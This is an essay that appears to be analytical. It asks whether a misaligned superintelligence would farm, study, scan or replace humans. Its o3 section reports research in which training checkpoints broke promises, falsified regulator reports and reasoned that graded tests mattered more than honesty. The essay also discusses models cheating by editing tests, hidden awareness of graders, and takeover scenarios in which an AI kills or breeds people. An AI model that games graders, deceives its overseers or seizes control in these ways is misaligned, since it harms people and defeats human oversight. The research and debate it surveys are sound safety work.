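When an AI wants approving responses from humans, a better machine no longer competes with a person for resources, because machines count toward W only if they lead to more human approval. The person competes only with other humans who approve more often or need fewer resources to keep.

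That competitor would probably win easily. The figures below are invented, except for 2,500 watts, which is roughly the average person's share of the world's energy use. They assume that the free person judges what the AI does once a minute for an hour a day, while the creature does so every six seconds for 16 hours a day.

| | Free person | Creature bred to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Power used | 2,500 watts | 500 watts |
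| Judgments a day | 60 | 9,600 |
| Share that approve | 50% | 100% |
| Approvals a day per kilowatt | 12 | 19,200 |

The creature yields 1,600 times as much approval from the same power. Changing the numbers substantially would not reverse the result, because a free person has other things to do and sometimes dislikes what the AI is doing.

An AI that wanted people for their labor would have little reason to raise children, because it could build vast numbers of robots before the children grew up. Robots couldn't provide human approval, so an AI that wanted approval might be willing to wait. It could breed people over many generations to be eager to approve, much as farmers bred chickens for meat, or edit their genes to get the same result sooner. An AI with this goal would therefore treat people, or their descendants, more like livestock than an AI with any other goal would.

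The size of the farm would depend on how much approval the AI wanted. If it wanted as much as possible, it would have reason to cover planets with approving creatures, but a few offices might be enough if it only wanted someone to approve each of its decisions. The AI in *AI 2027* spends most of its resources on other things.

How well the creatures lived would depend on whether the AI wanted them to feel approval or only to express it. The way to get sincere approval with the fewest resources may be to make creatures that are easily pleased, and these might be fairly content. An AI that cared only about the expression could get it with a drug, a wire in the motor cortex or the threat of pain.

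The outcome would depend just as much on what the AI classed as human. Models have never had to decide in training whether something with a human face, a quarter of a human brain and no desire to go anywhere counts as a person. If the AI's definition was loose, the creatures could become simpler with each generation, and if a program that talked like a person counted, the AI could do without bodies altogether. A stricter definition would keep the creatures closer to us, but only in the features it specified.

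### The considered approval of free people

An AI that wanted the considered approval of free and informed people could not get it by drugging them, lying to them or punishing anyone who objected, because people treated that way would not be free and informed. It would have to let people find out what it was doing and leave them able to refuse.

Even this goal would protect people only if it ruled out some shortcuts. An AI that tried to minimize the number of objections could reduce it to zero by killing everyone. One that tried to maximize the share of people who approve could kill the critics. If six billion of eight billion people approved, killing the other two billion would raise the share from 75% to 100%.

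Breeding creatures that approve of the AI is a harder shortcut to exclude. Such a creature could know all the facts, be free to leave its office and still sincerely approve of everything, because the AI had designed it to. The goal would have to refer to people whose existence and tastes the AI had not arranged, starting with those alive now. Nobody knows exactly how to define that group, since an AI that ran the world would affect what later generations liked whether it meant to or not.

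Paul Christiano proposed something close to this goal in 2014. His "approval-directed" AI would take whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. It wouldn't need an actual rating, only a good prediction of one. If it predicted well, people would be safe from it because they would rate any plan that involved killing or caging them very low.

An AI that acts on what people would approve of could carry on without any human raters. It would spare people because they want to be spared, not because they are useful. This motive is closer to caring about people than to keeping them for what they produce, and the argument from cheaper substitutes is not meant to apply to an AI that cares about people.

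### An experiment on o3

A model whose goal is a high score behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between these goals by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained it on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewarded and what someone else preferred. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, because the model might then have just copied the behavior.

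Most of the invented preferences concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that the grader liked double quotes and users liked single ones, while another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs written with double quotes, the measure is

R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

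A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The study reports most results in log-odds so that changes still show up in habits that are already very common or very rare. The documents had to give two parties opposing tastes because in early trials, when they described only one party's taste, the models tended to infer that the others shared it.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

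They then tested four checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, a fictional European Union law. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three matters of style and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The results changed much less across checkpoints for pairs without the grader.

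Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
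|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly as often before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. Its behavior did change when it learned that the grader wanted honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership did not. A similar gap appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

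The late checkpoint's transcripts sometimes included its reasons for breaking a promise. In one, it recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed, and decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

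The grader in these documents is an automatic program, while users and leadership are people. If a model sides with the grader, that is evidence that it wants a high score and evidence against it wanting what people would approve of on reflection. We learn little about whether a model might want approving responses from humans, because the experiment never offered any. Nor do we learn whether the model wants the score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training that would change it.

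### How far the result generalizes

Højmark and colleagues note that their evidence of an increase comes from one training run, and that most of the tasks were short and simple. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one matter of style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

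On December 4, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same method did not produce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after this kind of training. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce it. The method could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

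The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that companies give models before release. A commenter in an online discussion objected that released Claude models often recognize a staged temptation and act accordingly, which a model trained only for capabilities would not do. Bronson Schoen, one of the o3 researchers, agreed but attributed this to Claude's safety training. He expected an earlier Claude that had learned to cheat to behave as o3 had.

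It is less clear whether safety training changes what a model wants. A model that wants a high score could treat the training as information about what the grader rewards. It would then behave well whenever it thought a grader might be watching, and its developers would see the improvement they hoped for. There are hints that models keep track of graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up.

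### Why wanting a high score might spread

Biologists have a formula for how a trait spreads through a population, and AI researchers have begun to use it for training. If successful attempts are copied exactly, the Price equation gives the change in a trait's average level as

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is how well an attempt scores and w̄ is the average score. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 of 100 attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 50% of the rest. That makes 12 successes with the trait and 40 without. If the next round copies only the successes, the trait appears in 12 of 52 attempts, or 23%. After ten such rounds, it appears in about 61%.

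*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this formula on a toy model and on small language models. In the toy model, reward depends only on the quality of an action, but training also makes a second trait more common if it tends to accompany quality. A trait that tends to accompany low quality becomes rarer, and a trait that no action displays cannot spread. A taste for human approval could therefore spread in training without causing any high scores, provided the model already had some of it. Models learn about both people and graders from their pretraining text, so a taste for the approval of either could already be present.

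*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total amount of computing, favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

The prediction rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose thinking about the grader multiplies the chance of success by 1.2 on every kind of task, while a narrow trick multiplies it by 1.5 on one kind and has no effect on the others. Each round multiplies a trait's odds by its advantage in that round.

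| Ten rounds of training | Odds of the narrow trick | Odds of thinking about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| All on the kind of task the trick suits | × 58 | × 6.2 |
| One round on each of ten kinds of task | × 1.5 | × 6.2 |

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, proposes a similar hypothesis. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

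Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. Developers can also make the motives they want more competitive in training. In inoculation prompting, for example, they tell the model during training that a certain kind of cheating is allowed, so that cheating doesn't teach it to defy instructions.

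Companies increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. The model gets no approving response from a person, so this training can hardly teach it to want one. If the trend continues, models will be more likely to want high scores and less likely to want human responses. That would make a superintelligence less likely to farm creatures for their approval, though it would not make people any safer.

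### Would a real AI be so single-minded?

Bostrom's smile-maker and Mink each pursue one odd goal with great consistency, and some researchers doubt that real systems will. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a model's habits and need not become something it wants. People eat because evolution rewarded eating, but they rarely think about evolution when they do. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward, and they count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its actions.

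Another doubt is that AIs may fail through confusion, as a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal, rather than by systematically pursuing goals we did not intend. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a paper introduced on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, splits a model's errors into a consistent part, which recurs on every attempt at a task, and a part that varies between attempts. The varying part grew as models reasoned and acted for longer. In several settings, larger models were less consistent than smaller ones.

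Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that steady pursuit of a goal helps make a mind effective. Developers train models to finish long and difficult tasks, and a model that gets sidetracked doesn't finish them. A confused AI is also unlikely to take over the world, so AIs that did would tend to be more consistent. The hot-mess results are evidence about current models on the tasks tested, and a superintelligence would be far better at noticing when its actions conflicted.

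An AI could also have several goals, as the one in *AI 2027* does. One might require humans, while many others put the AI in competition with humans for land and energy. The mixture could also include some faint concern for people, so it is not obviously worse for us than a single strange goal.

The doubts make farming less likely in one respect. Breeding people for approval takes generations, and the AI would have to want much the same thing throughout, compared with perhaps a few months for killing them to clear some land. An AI whose goals drifted might start a farm and then lose interest in it.

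### Testing whether a goal refers to real people

The o3 method could help tell the remaining goals apart. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that one group of raters are real people and another group are convincing simulations, and teach a second copy the reverse. The documents would have to make clear that both groups' ratings affected the score equally. If both copies worked harder to please whichever group they believed was real, that would suggest they wanted something from humans in particular. If the belief made no difference, simulated raters would probably satisfy them just as well.

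This still would not distinguish wanting approving responses from wanting considered approval. Testing that would require giving the model a chance to win a real person's approval by misleading them. A model that wanted only the response would mislead people whenever it expected to get away with it. One that wanted considered approval would tell them the truth and accept a refusal, even after learning that the grader rewarded deception and that nobody would ever find out. The late o3 checkpoint did much worse, since whether it kept its word depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted.

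Models can spoil such tests by recognizing them. When researchers stated a grader's preference in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Teaching the belief through training is meant to avoid this, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure it will work on models capable enough to notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

Creatures bred to approve are harder to test for because no current model can make them. Researchers could describe such creatures in a simulated world and see whether the model treated their approval as equal to a person's. Treating it as equal would be an informative failure, but a model that rejected the creatures might only have learned that people like that answer.

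## Humans as objects of study

People keep most laboratory animals to learn from them. A researcher who gives a mouse a drug may want to know whether the drug damages the liver, and usually has no other use for the mouse. An AI that no longer needed human labor, data or approval might still want to learn about humans.

Katy Taylor and Laura Rego Alvarez estimated in 2019 that scientists worldwide used about 192 million animals in 2015. The estimate is rough because many countries publish poor figures or none, but it is far below the 23 billion animals alive on factory farms at any given time.

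Researchers in Great Britain carried out 2.54 million procedures on living animals in 2025, the fewest in any year under a law passed in 1986, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). About 1.32 million were for experiments. The other 1.22 million were for creating and breeding genetically altered animals, and 85% of those were to maintain existing strains.

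| Animals | Share of experimental procedures, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 56% | −10% | Basic research |
| Fish | 16% | −6% | Basic research |
| Birds | 10% | +14% | Applied research, above all on animal diseases |
| Rats | 9% | −17% | Safety and other tests that the law requires |
| Cats, dogs, horses and primates | 1% | +7% | Mostly tests that the law requires |

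British researchers may use a cat, dog, horse or primate only if they can show that no other species would do. Even so, experimental procedures on dogs rose by 9% and those on primates by 15%, mainly to test the safety of medical products. Horses account for 12,101 of the 17,317 procedures in the last row, although only 100 of the horses were new to research. Laboratories mostly use these horses as a source of blood for other work, as they use horseshoe crabs, rather than as test subjects like mice.

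### Why an experiment is hard to replace

A substitute for animal insulin only had to match a known molecule, but a researcher testing a new drug on a rat doesn't yet know what result a substitute would have to match. For example, a drug might be harmless until the liver turns it into something that damages the heart, which a test on heart cells alone would miss. The rat has a liver, a heart and everything that connects them, so the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which parts matter.

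Most laboratory animals are themselves imperfect substitutes for the people researchers want to learn about. In 2000, Harry Olson and colleagues looked at 150 drugs that had harmed people and found that animal tests had predicted 71% of the harms. Rodent tests alone had predicted 43%. To replace animals, a new method only has to predict human reactions better than they do, and some methods already can on narrow questions.

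An organ chip is a small device that grows living human cells beside channels of flowing fluid. In 2022 Lorna Ewart and colleagues, most of them from the chip maker Emulate, tested 27 drugs on 870 liver chips. The chips identified 87% of the drugs that were toxic to patients' livers and did not flag any safe drug as toxic. In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues tested 62 drugs on computer simulations of human heart cells and predicted with 89% accuracy which ones would disturb the heart's rhythm, compared with about 75% for animal studies. But each method covers one organ, and drug companies also want warning of harms that nobody thought to look for.

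Bird research is different because researchers are often trying to learn about birds, not humans. A vaccine for chickens has to work in chickens, so testing it on human cells on a chip would not help. Birds were also the only one of the four most-used animal groups whose use in research rose in 2025, though a single year's change could have many causes.

### Plans to phase out animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for making animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years. It begins with monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that attach to a particular target in the body. The target often differs between species, so a monkey's reaction can be misleading. In December 2025 the agency proposed letting developers shorten or skip six-month monkey studies for many of these drugs.

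The British government published its own strategy in November 2025. It planned to end required animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026, and tests of botulinum toxin on mice in 2027. For studies of how dogs and primates absorb and break down drugs, it aimed only for a cut of at least 35% by 2030. The order makes sense because irritation is a fairly simple reaction that scientists can look for in cultured cells, while a drug's path through the body involves many organs.

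Progress in 2026 has been gradual, as with the FDA's revised guidance on endotoxin tests. British figures released in July show that experimental procedures fell 8%, but nearly all of the year they cover came before the strategy, so they can't show whether it is working.

An AI's research on humans would be more like the chicken vaccine than the rat test if the AI wanted to learn about humans themselves. If it only wanted to learn about intelligent life in general, humans would be stand-ins, and it could look for better ones.

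### Musk's argument that humanity is interesting

Elon Musk has argued since he founded xAI in 2023 that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He reasoned then that such an AI would favor humanity because a world with humans is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

Musk made a stronger version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes next. Eliminating people would free resources for only a few more robots, and the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity". If the extra robots were copies of existing ones, they would teach it almost nothing. Musk added that these were probabilities, not certainties, and that he did not expect humans to control something so much more intelligent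 than themselves.

This argument is better than the one from low upkeep because it gives the AI a reason to spend the resources. In the substitution condition, V − U ≥ W, V is now above zero, while U and W are still tiny by a superintelligence's standards. The argument does not require the AI to be kind. No machine can simply manufacture this information, since only humanity can show what humanity will actually do. Extinction is also irreversible, so an AI unsure of what it might later want to know would have a reason to wait.

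Musk returned to the subject in an interview with the writer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August and broadcast on October 20. According to the Chinese news report *马斯克发出惊人预言* (快科技, 2026), he suggested that a superintelligence would probably have little interest in ruling people, much as people don't manage the lives of forest chimpanzees, and that a curious one might prefer to see humanity continue and spread to other planets. In 虎嗅's account of the interview, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), the AI observes people from a distance, as people would observe chimpanzees in a reserve, and values human civilization as a sample of how life can develop.

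Patel's main objection was that even if people are more interesting than rocks, an AI might be able to make something more interesting from the same atoms. Musk answered that more copies of the same robot would be dull, and Patel replied that an AI could make a million different kinds of robot. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Musk as not especially concerned about whether humans survive, provided the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

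Musk's comparison with chimpanzees is less comforting than he suggests. Patel noted that humans try to understand the universe but have not expanded the chimpanzees' range. The chimpanzee population has fallen from probably a million or more a century ago to roughly 170,000 to 300,000 now.

Scientists have also used chimpanzees as laboratory animals, but turned out to have little need for them. In 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, decided to retire most of its roughly 360 chimpanzees but keep up to 50 for possible research. By November 2015 it had received only one request to use them, which the applicant withdrew, so it decided to retire those too. Many people still found chimpanzees fascinating, but this was no longer a reason to keep them in laboratories.

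### Curiosity without kindness

In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. To compare the two, it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens.

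Even an AI curious about happy people would eventually learn what it wanted to know and move on. Alexander points out that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats, seen what happened, and gone back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. An AI might find that the most complex thing about humans is how their fingerprints form, and so need only large numbers of fingers. Or, after a thousand years of studying people, it might find intelligent lizards more interesting.

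An AI could be interested in humans without needing many of them. Fortune (2023) compared Musk's plan with the 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer destroys humanity except for five people, whom it tortures forever. The computer hates people, so the story is weak evidence about a merely curious AI, but it is an example of an AI that needs only a few people for its purpose.

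Alexander also doubts that anyone knows how to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Rewarding it for exploring jungles and distant moons might teach it to want complete knowledge of the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. If it was curious only about things that already existed, it might forbid people to have children, because children would complicate its work. Random noise is more complex than a human being by some mathematical definitions, so an AI that sought complexity could replace people with noise.

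Yudkowsky and Soares make a different objection in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest picking any concrete measure of "truth" and asking whether humans are the best way to maximize it. An AI that wanted as many true statements as possible could generate sums like 2 + 2 = 4. If it wanted the kinds of truths that people tend to express, it would still have better ways to get them than keeping people around to talk.

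This argument works well against the idea that an AI would keep people as sources of truth, but less well against Musk's strongest version, in which the AI studies people themselves. A machine can discover more mathematics than any human, but it can't find out how a particular human body reacts to a drug without information from that body or one like it. For an AI that studies people, the substitutes are smaller samples of people and whatever it can preserve of them after they die.

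### How many people, and for how long

Musk compares keeping humanity with eliminating it, but an AI could also keep any number of people in between. If it kept people to study, the number would depend on how much it could learn from each additional person.

Suppose an AI wants to know the average human response to something. With n subjects, the expected squared error of its estimate is σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ. Let L be what the AI loses for each unit of squared error, and c the full cost of a subject, meaning upkeep plus the value of the best other use of the same resources. The total cost is

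Lσ²/n + cn

and it is lowest when

n = σ√(L/c)

The best number of subjects therefore grows only with the square root of the answer's value to the AI. In the table, this value is Lσ²/c, the loss from relying on a single subject divided by the cost of one subject.

| Value of the answer | Subjects worth keeping |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million |
| 64 billion billion | 8 billion |

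An AI that valued the answer a trillion times as much as the resources needed to keep one subject would keep one person in 8,000. To justify keeping everyone for this question alone, it would have to value the answer 64 million times as much as that.

An AI with many questions would want more subjects, especially if the experiments were destructive. With 1,000 questions, each of which would justify using 1,000 subjects on its own, it would need a million people if every experiment used up its subjects, but about 32,000 would be enough if the same people could serve for every question. UK Biobank, a British research project, reuses its subjects in this way. It recruited about 500,000 volunteers, and thousands of studies have drawn on their data.

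Existing records would further reduce the number of human subjects an AI needed. If its archive were already as informative as a study of 500,000 people, the AI would want no new subjects for any question that justified studying fewer than that. Rare traits require larger samples. A sample needs about three million people to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a one-in-a-million trait. But if the trait were inherited, an AI that had everyone's genome could search for a person who had it, then clone them.

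Returns also fall over time. Suppose each year of study answers a tenth of the remaining questions, and the first year's answers are worth 100,000 times what the subjects cost. The yearly value drops below the cost after about 109 years. If every answer were worth 1,000 times more, the study would continue for only another 66 years. The one-tenth figure is invented. An AI could probably analyze results very quickly, but to find out how people age over 80 years, it would have to wait 80 years or trust a prediction.

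History may be an exception, because people keep producing more of it. An AI that wanted to know what humanity would do in the next thousand years would have a reason to keep a whole society going and not interfere. This is the most hopeful version of Musk's argument. However, one society gives only one history, and an experimenter would normally want several. A hundred isolated populations of 10,000 people, a million in total, would teach an AI more about what shapes societies than one world of eight billion. The AI might leave some of these populations alone and cause famine or plague in the others.

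To keep humans for study, an AI would also have to find their history still worth watching after a thousand years. If its predictions became good enough, it would learn little from the real events. If it valued surprise, it could find that in many things that need less land than people do.

### Cages and ordinary lives

In the formula, n is proportional to σ, so halving the differences between subjects halves the number needed. This is why laboratories breed nearly identical mice. An AI could do the same with people by cloning them and raising the clones in identical rooms, which would be livestock-like treatment on a small scale.

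Uniform animals can give misleading results, though. In 2016 Lalit Beura and colleagues found that very clean laboratory mice had immune systems resembling those of newborn humans, while pet-store mice had immune systems more like those of adults. An AI studying how ordinary people live would have to let some people live ordinary lives. Conditions would depend on the question, since people would need a fair amount of freedom in a study of friendship but would have to go hungry in a study of starvation.

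In Britain, the Home Office classed only 1% of experimental procedures on animals in 2025 as severe, or roughly 13,000. But the government licenses these experiments and requires researchers to limit suffering, and many researchers would want to do so anyway. An indifferent AI would avoid causing distress only where distress would spoil the results.

### Records, genomes and brain scans

Alexander suggested that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and simulate the rest. He predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone and then vaporize them as an inconvenience. Similarly, the AI in *AI 2027* keeps its scans of the dead "for future study or revival", along with genomes and some brain scans of other species. Alexander helped write that scenario, so the two predictions aren't independent.

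*AI 2027* says in a footnote to its PDF edition that, because the scans exist, only a few people "arguably" died. That would be true only if someone eventually revives the copies and a revived copy counts as the same person. The scenario's AI strongly wants to gain knowledge and covers the Earth with laboratories and particle colliders, but no living humans remain for it to study.

Different kinds of records would preserve different amounts of what an AI might want to know:

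| What the AI keeps | What it could learn | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes | Inherited traits and ancestry | Memories, and how the genes work in a living body |
| Writing, video and medical files | What people did and how their bodies responded | How they would respond to something new |
| Brain scans | Memories and skills, if the AI can read them | The rest of the body, and any detail the scan failed to capture |
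| Living people | How whole bodies and societies respond | The same person's response to the same moment under different conditions |

The last row shows an advantage a good simulation would have over a living subject. An AI could start two copies of a scanned person from exactly the same state, tell one a lie, and compare what they do. It can't do that with a living person, who will remember the first conversation. Whether the copies could suffer is a separate question.

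Storage would take few resources. A rough description of the connections in one brain might fill a petabyte (a million gigabytes). In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski showed that synthetic DNA could store 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, one brain would take about 5 milligrams, and eight billion brains about 37 tons. The raw images would take up far more space, but an AI could discard them after extracting what it needed.

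The harder problem is knowing what to record. Scientists mapped nearly all the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and published a complete map of a fruit fly's brain in 2024. They still keep live worms and flies, partly because the maps leave out much of how the cells change and affect one another. A superintelligence would presumably do far better, but it could be sure that its simulations were accurate only by comparing them with living people. It would therefore have a reason to keep some people until it stopped finding errors.

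To avoid breeding a strain constantly, many mouse laboratories keep an archive of frozen sperm or embryos and thaw them when someone wants the mice. They still need a living female to carry the embryos. An AI with frozen human embryos would need either a few women or an artificial womb. With an artificial womb, it could go for centuries without keeping any living humans.

### Keeping humans for aliens

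An AI might also keep humans, or records of them, in case it met aliens who wanted them. Soares has suggested that an AI that wanted paperclips might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case another civilization later offered paperclips for the scans. Friendly aliens might then revive the people and give them somewhere to live. But he thinks it would be foolish to count on this, because someone would have to want humans in particular, out of everything in the universe they could spend resources on.

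Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, takes the idea more seriously, and the possibility of such trades is one of his reasons for thinking an AI might spare people. Carl Shulman, who has long written about AI risk, raised a similar objection to Soares's argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. He said the argument left out people's value for trade and science, and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond.

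The sale would probably be a long way off. *AI 2027* puts the nearest aliens more than 50 million light years away. Even if both civilizations expanded toward each other at almost the speed of light, they would not meet for about 25 million years. Over that time, feeding one person and then each successor, at 100 watts, would take 22 billion kilowatt-hours. Storing a few milligrams of DNA would take far less energy, even with the protection and recopying it would need.

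So an AI would keep living people for this purpose only if it expected aliens to pay much more for them than for records. Aliens who cared about humans might refuse to pay an AI that had killed the people it scanned, since buying the scans could encourage other AIs to kill first and sell later. Or they might accept the scans as the only remaining way to save anyone. An AI couldn't ask them beforehand, so it might keep a small living population as insurance.

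A superintelligence could also study humans to predict how aliens would behave. Humans are valuable evidence because they are the only technological species anyone has seen. But they share one evolutionary history, so studying eight billion people would reveal little more about alien minds than studying a few thousand. To learn which human traits are common among intelligent species, an AI would have to look at other species. It could simulate them evolving under different conditions, much as Alexander imagined a curious AI simulating a trillion intelligent beings after it had finished with people.

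### What happens when the study ends

Study gives an AI a more durable reason to keep humans than physical labor does, because robots can't replace humans as subjects of research on humans. But the number kept would probably be small, perhaps thousands or a few million, unless the AI wanted an extraordinary amount of detail. Laboratories would be a better precedent than factory farms for how these humans would be treated, though the treatment would not necessarily be kinder. If scans and simulations became good enough, the AI might not need living subjects.

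When NIH stopped using chimpanzees, many were healthy and could live for decades. Congress had set up sanctuaries for retired research chimpanzees in 2000, and the government helped pay for their care, because enough people thought the chimpanzees were owed a retirement. Researchers usually kill laboratory mice after an experiment. An indifferent AI would have no reason to build a sanctuary for people once it had learned what it wanted from them.

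## Digital minds as the substitute

A mouse or a hen matters to many people because it is probably sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Tractors and vats of yeast making insulin are not sentient. But a superintelligence might replace people with digital minds, which might be able to suffer. The horseshoe crab test is a small precedent for this kind of substitution, because it spared rabbits while harming crabs.

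### West's argument that efficient methods are painless

Ben West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, gives a reason to expect that substitutes will feel nothing. He had once thought the future would probably be bad, because farm animals far outnumber people and technology had made their lives worse. Once farmers had vitamins and antibiotics, for example, they could keep chickens indoors and pack them tightly. A friend changed his mind over lunch in 2014 with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

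1. People are generally lazy, not evil.
2. So they will cause suffering only where it saves them effort.
3. The most efficient ways to solve problems don't seem to involve suffering.
4. So as technology improves, people will move toward methods that don't involve suffering.
5. People will also make a small effort to avoid suffering, and technology reduces the effort needed.
6. So the future will contain less net suffering, and will be good.

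West's examples are meat grown without an animal, trucks that replaced horses, and industrialization, which he thought had made slavery unnecessary in much of the United States. He adds that some shoppers pay extra for chocolate made without slave labor, while no large group pays extra for cruelty, so even a weak average preference would favor less cruelty. One reader objected that suffering could shrink as a share of all experience and still grow in total if the population became vastly larger.

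### What changes when the owner is indifferent

West was writing about a future run by people. An indifferent AI is lazy in his sense because it causes suffering only when that serves its goal. Steps 1 to 4 would therefore apply to it too, but step 5 would not.

Suppose a sentient worker takes s units of resources to run, and an equally good worker that feels nothing takes n. An owner who would give up a units to avoid the suffering chooses the unfeeling worker when

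n − s < a

If s is 100 and the owner would give up 10, the owner will choose the unfeeling worker at any cost below 110. For an indifferent AI, a is zero. It would choose the sentient worker if the unfeeling one cost 101, and if they cost the same, it would have no reason to find out which one was sentient. An AI with a very faint concern for suffering would choose the unfeeling worker if the costs were close enough, but a fully indifferent AI would do so only if step 3 were true.

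*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that most of the expected harm in the long-term future plausibly comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents. In a comment on West's essay, Brian Tomasik, who writes about future suffering, thought the future was at least 80% likely to follow values very alien to ours, and gave even odds that such a future would be bad on balance. Together, these estimates make a bad future at least 40% likely. He also noted that if efficient methods don't involve consciousness, they remove happiness as well as suffering.

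### Buhler's objection

In *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, Jim Buhler (2023) accepts that step 3 fits the past but thinks it fails for the long-term future. People replaced working animals and slaves with machines because living bodies have physical limits that machines don't share. The suffering accompanied those limits but was not one of them, so machines would still have done the job better if the animals and slaves had felt nothing.

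If horses had eaten, slept and tired as they do but had no experiences, a farmer in 1930 would have had the same reasons to buy a tractor. The replacement of horses by tractors is therefore evidence that living bodies are inefficient, but it is almost no evidence about whether suffering is inefficient. A digital mind could work without sleep, and its owner could copy it in moments. Buhler calls the past link between efficiency and less suffering a lucky coincidence and sees no reason to expect it to continue.

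Vasco Grilo, a commenter, replied that suffering can limit output. Past a certain point, worse conditions kill or injure so many animals that the owner loses money. Buhler answered that hens with the same bodily needs but no feelings would impose the same limit, and Grilo agreed.

The objection is narrower than the post's title suggests. Buhler tentatively accepts step 5, though he considers it weak support, and he doesn't claim that the future will be bad. His objection removes West's historical evidence but leaves open whether efficient digital minds would suffer. He also mentions that future suffering need not be digital, because someone could redesign living things to be far more useful than today's animals.

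### Quicksort and the sad paperclip maximizer

West replied with the example of quicksort, a common method for sorting a list. He was fairly confident that quicksort doesn't suffer, and that any sorting program that did would be slower. He didn't know whether this would hold for more complex programs, but he would have been surprised if Buhler were more than 90% confident that it would not.

West called quicksort provably the most efficient way to sort, which is slightly too strong. Any method that compares pairs of items needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons on average to sort n randomly ordered items. For a million items that is about 18.5 million, while basic quicksort averages about 24.8 million. But this minimum still supports his argument, because a program close to it has few steps to spare for anything else. Nobody knows the minimum number of steps for running a factory or predicting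 what a person will do, so we can't tell whether the best program for those tasks would have steps to spare for feelings, or would need them.

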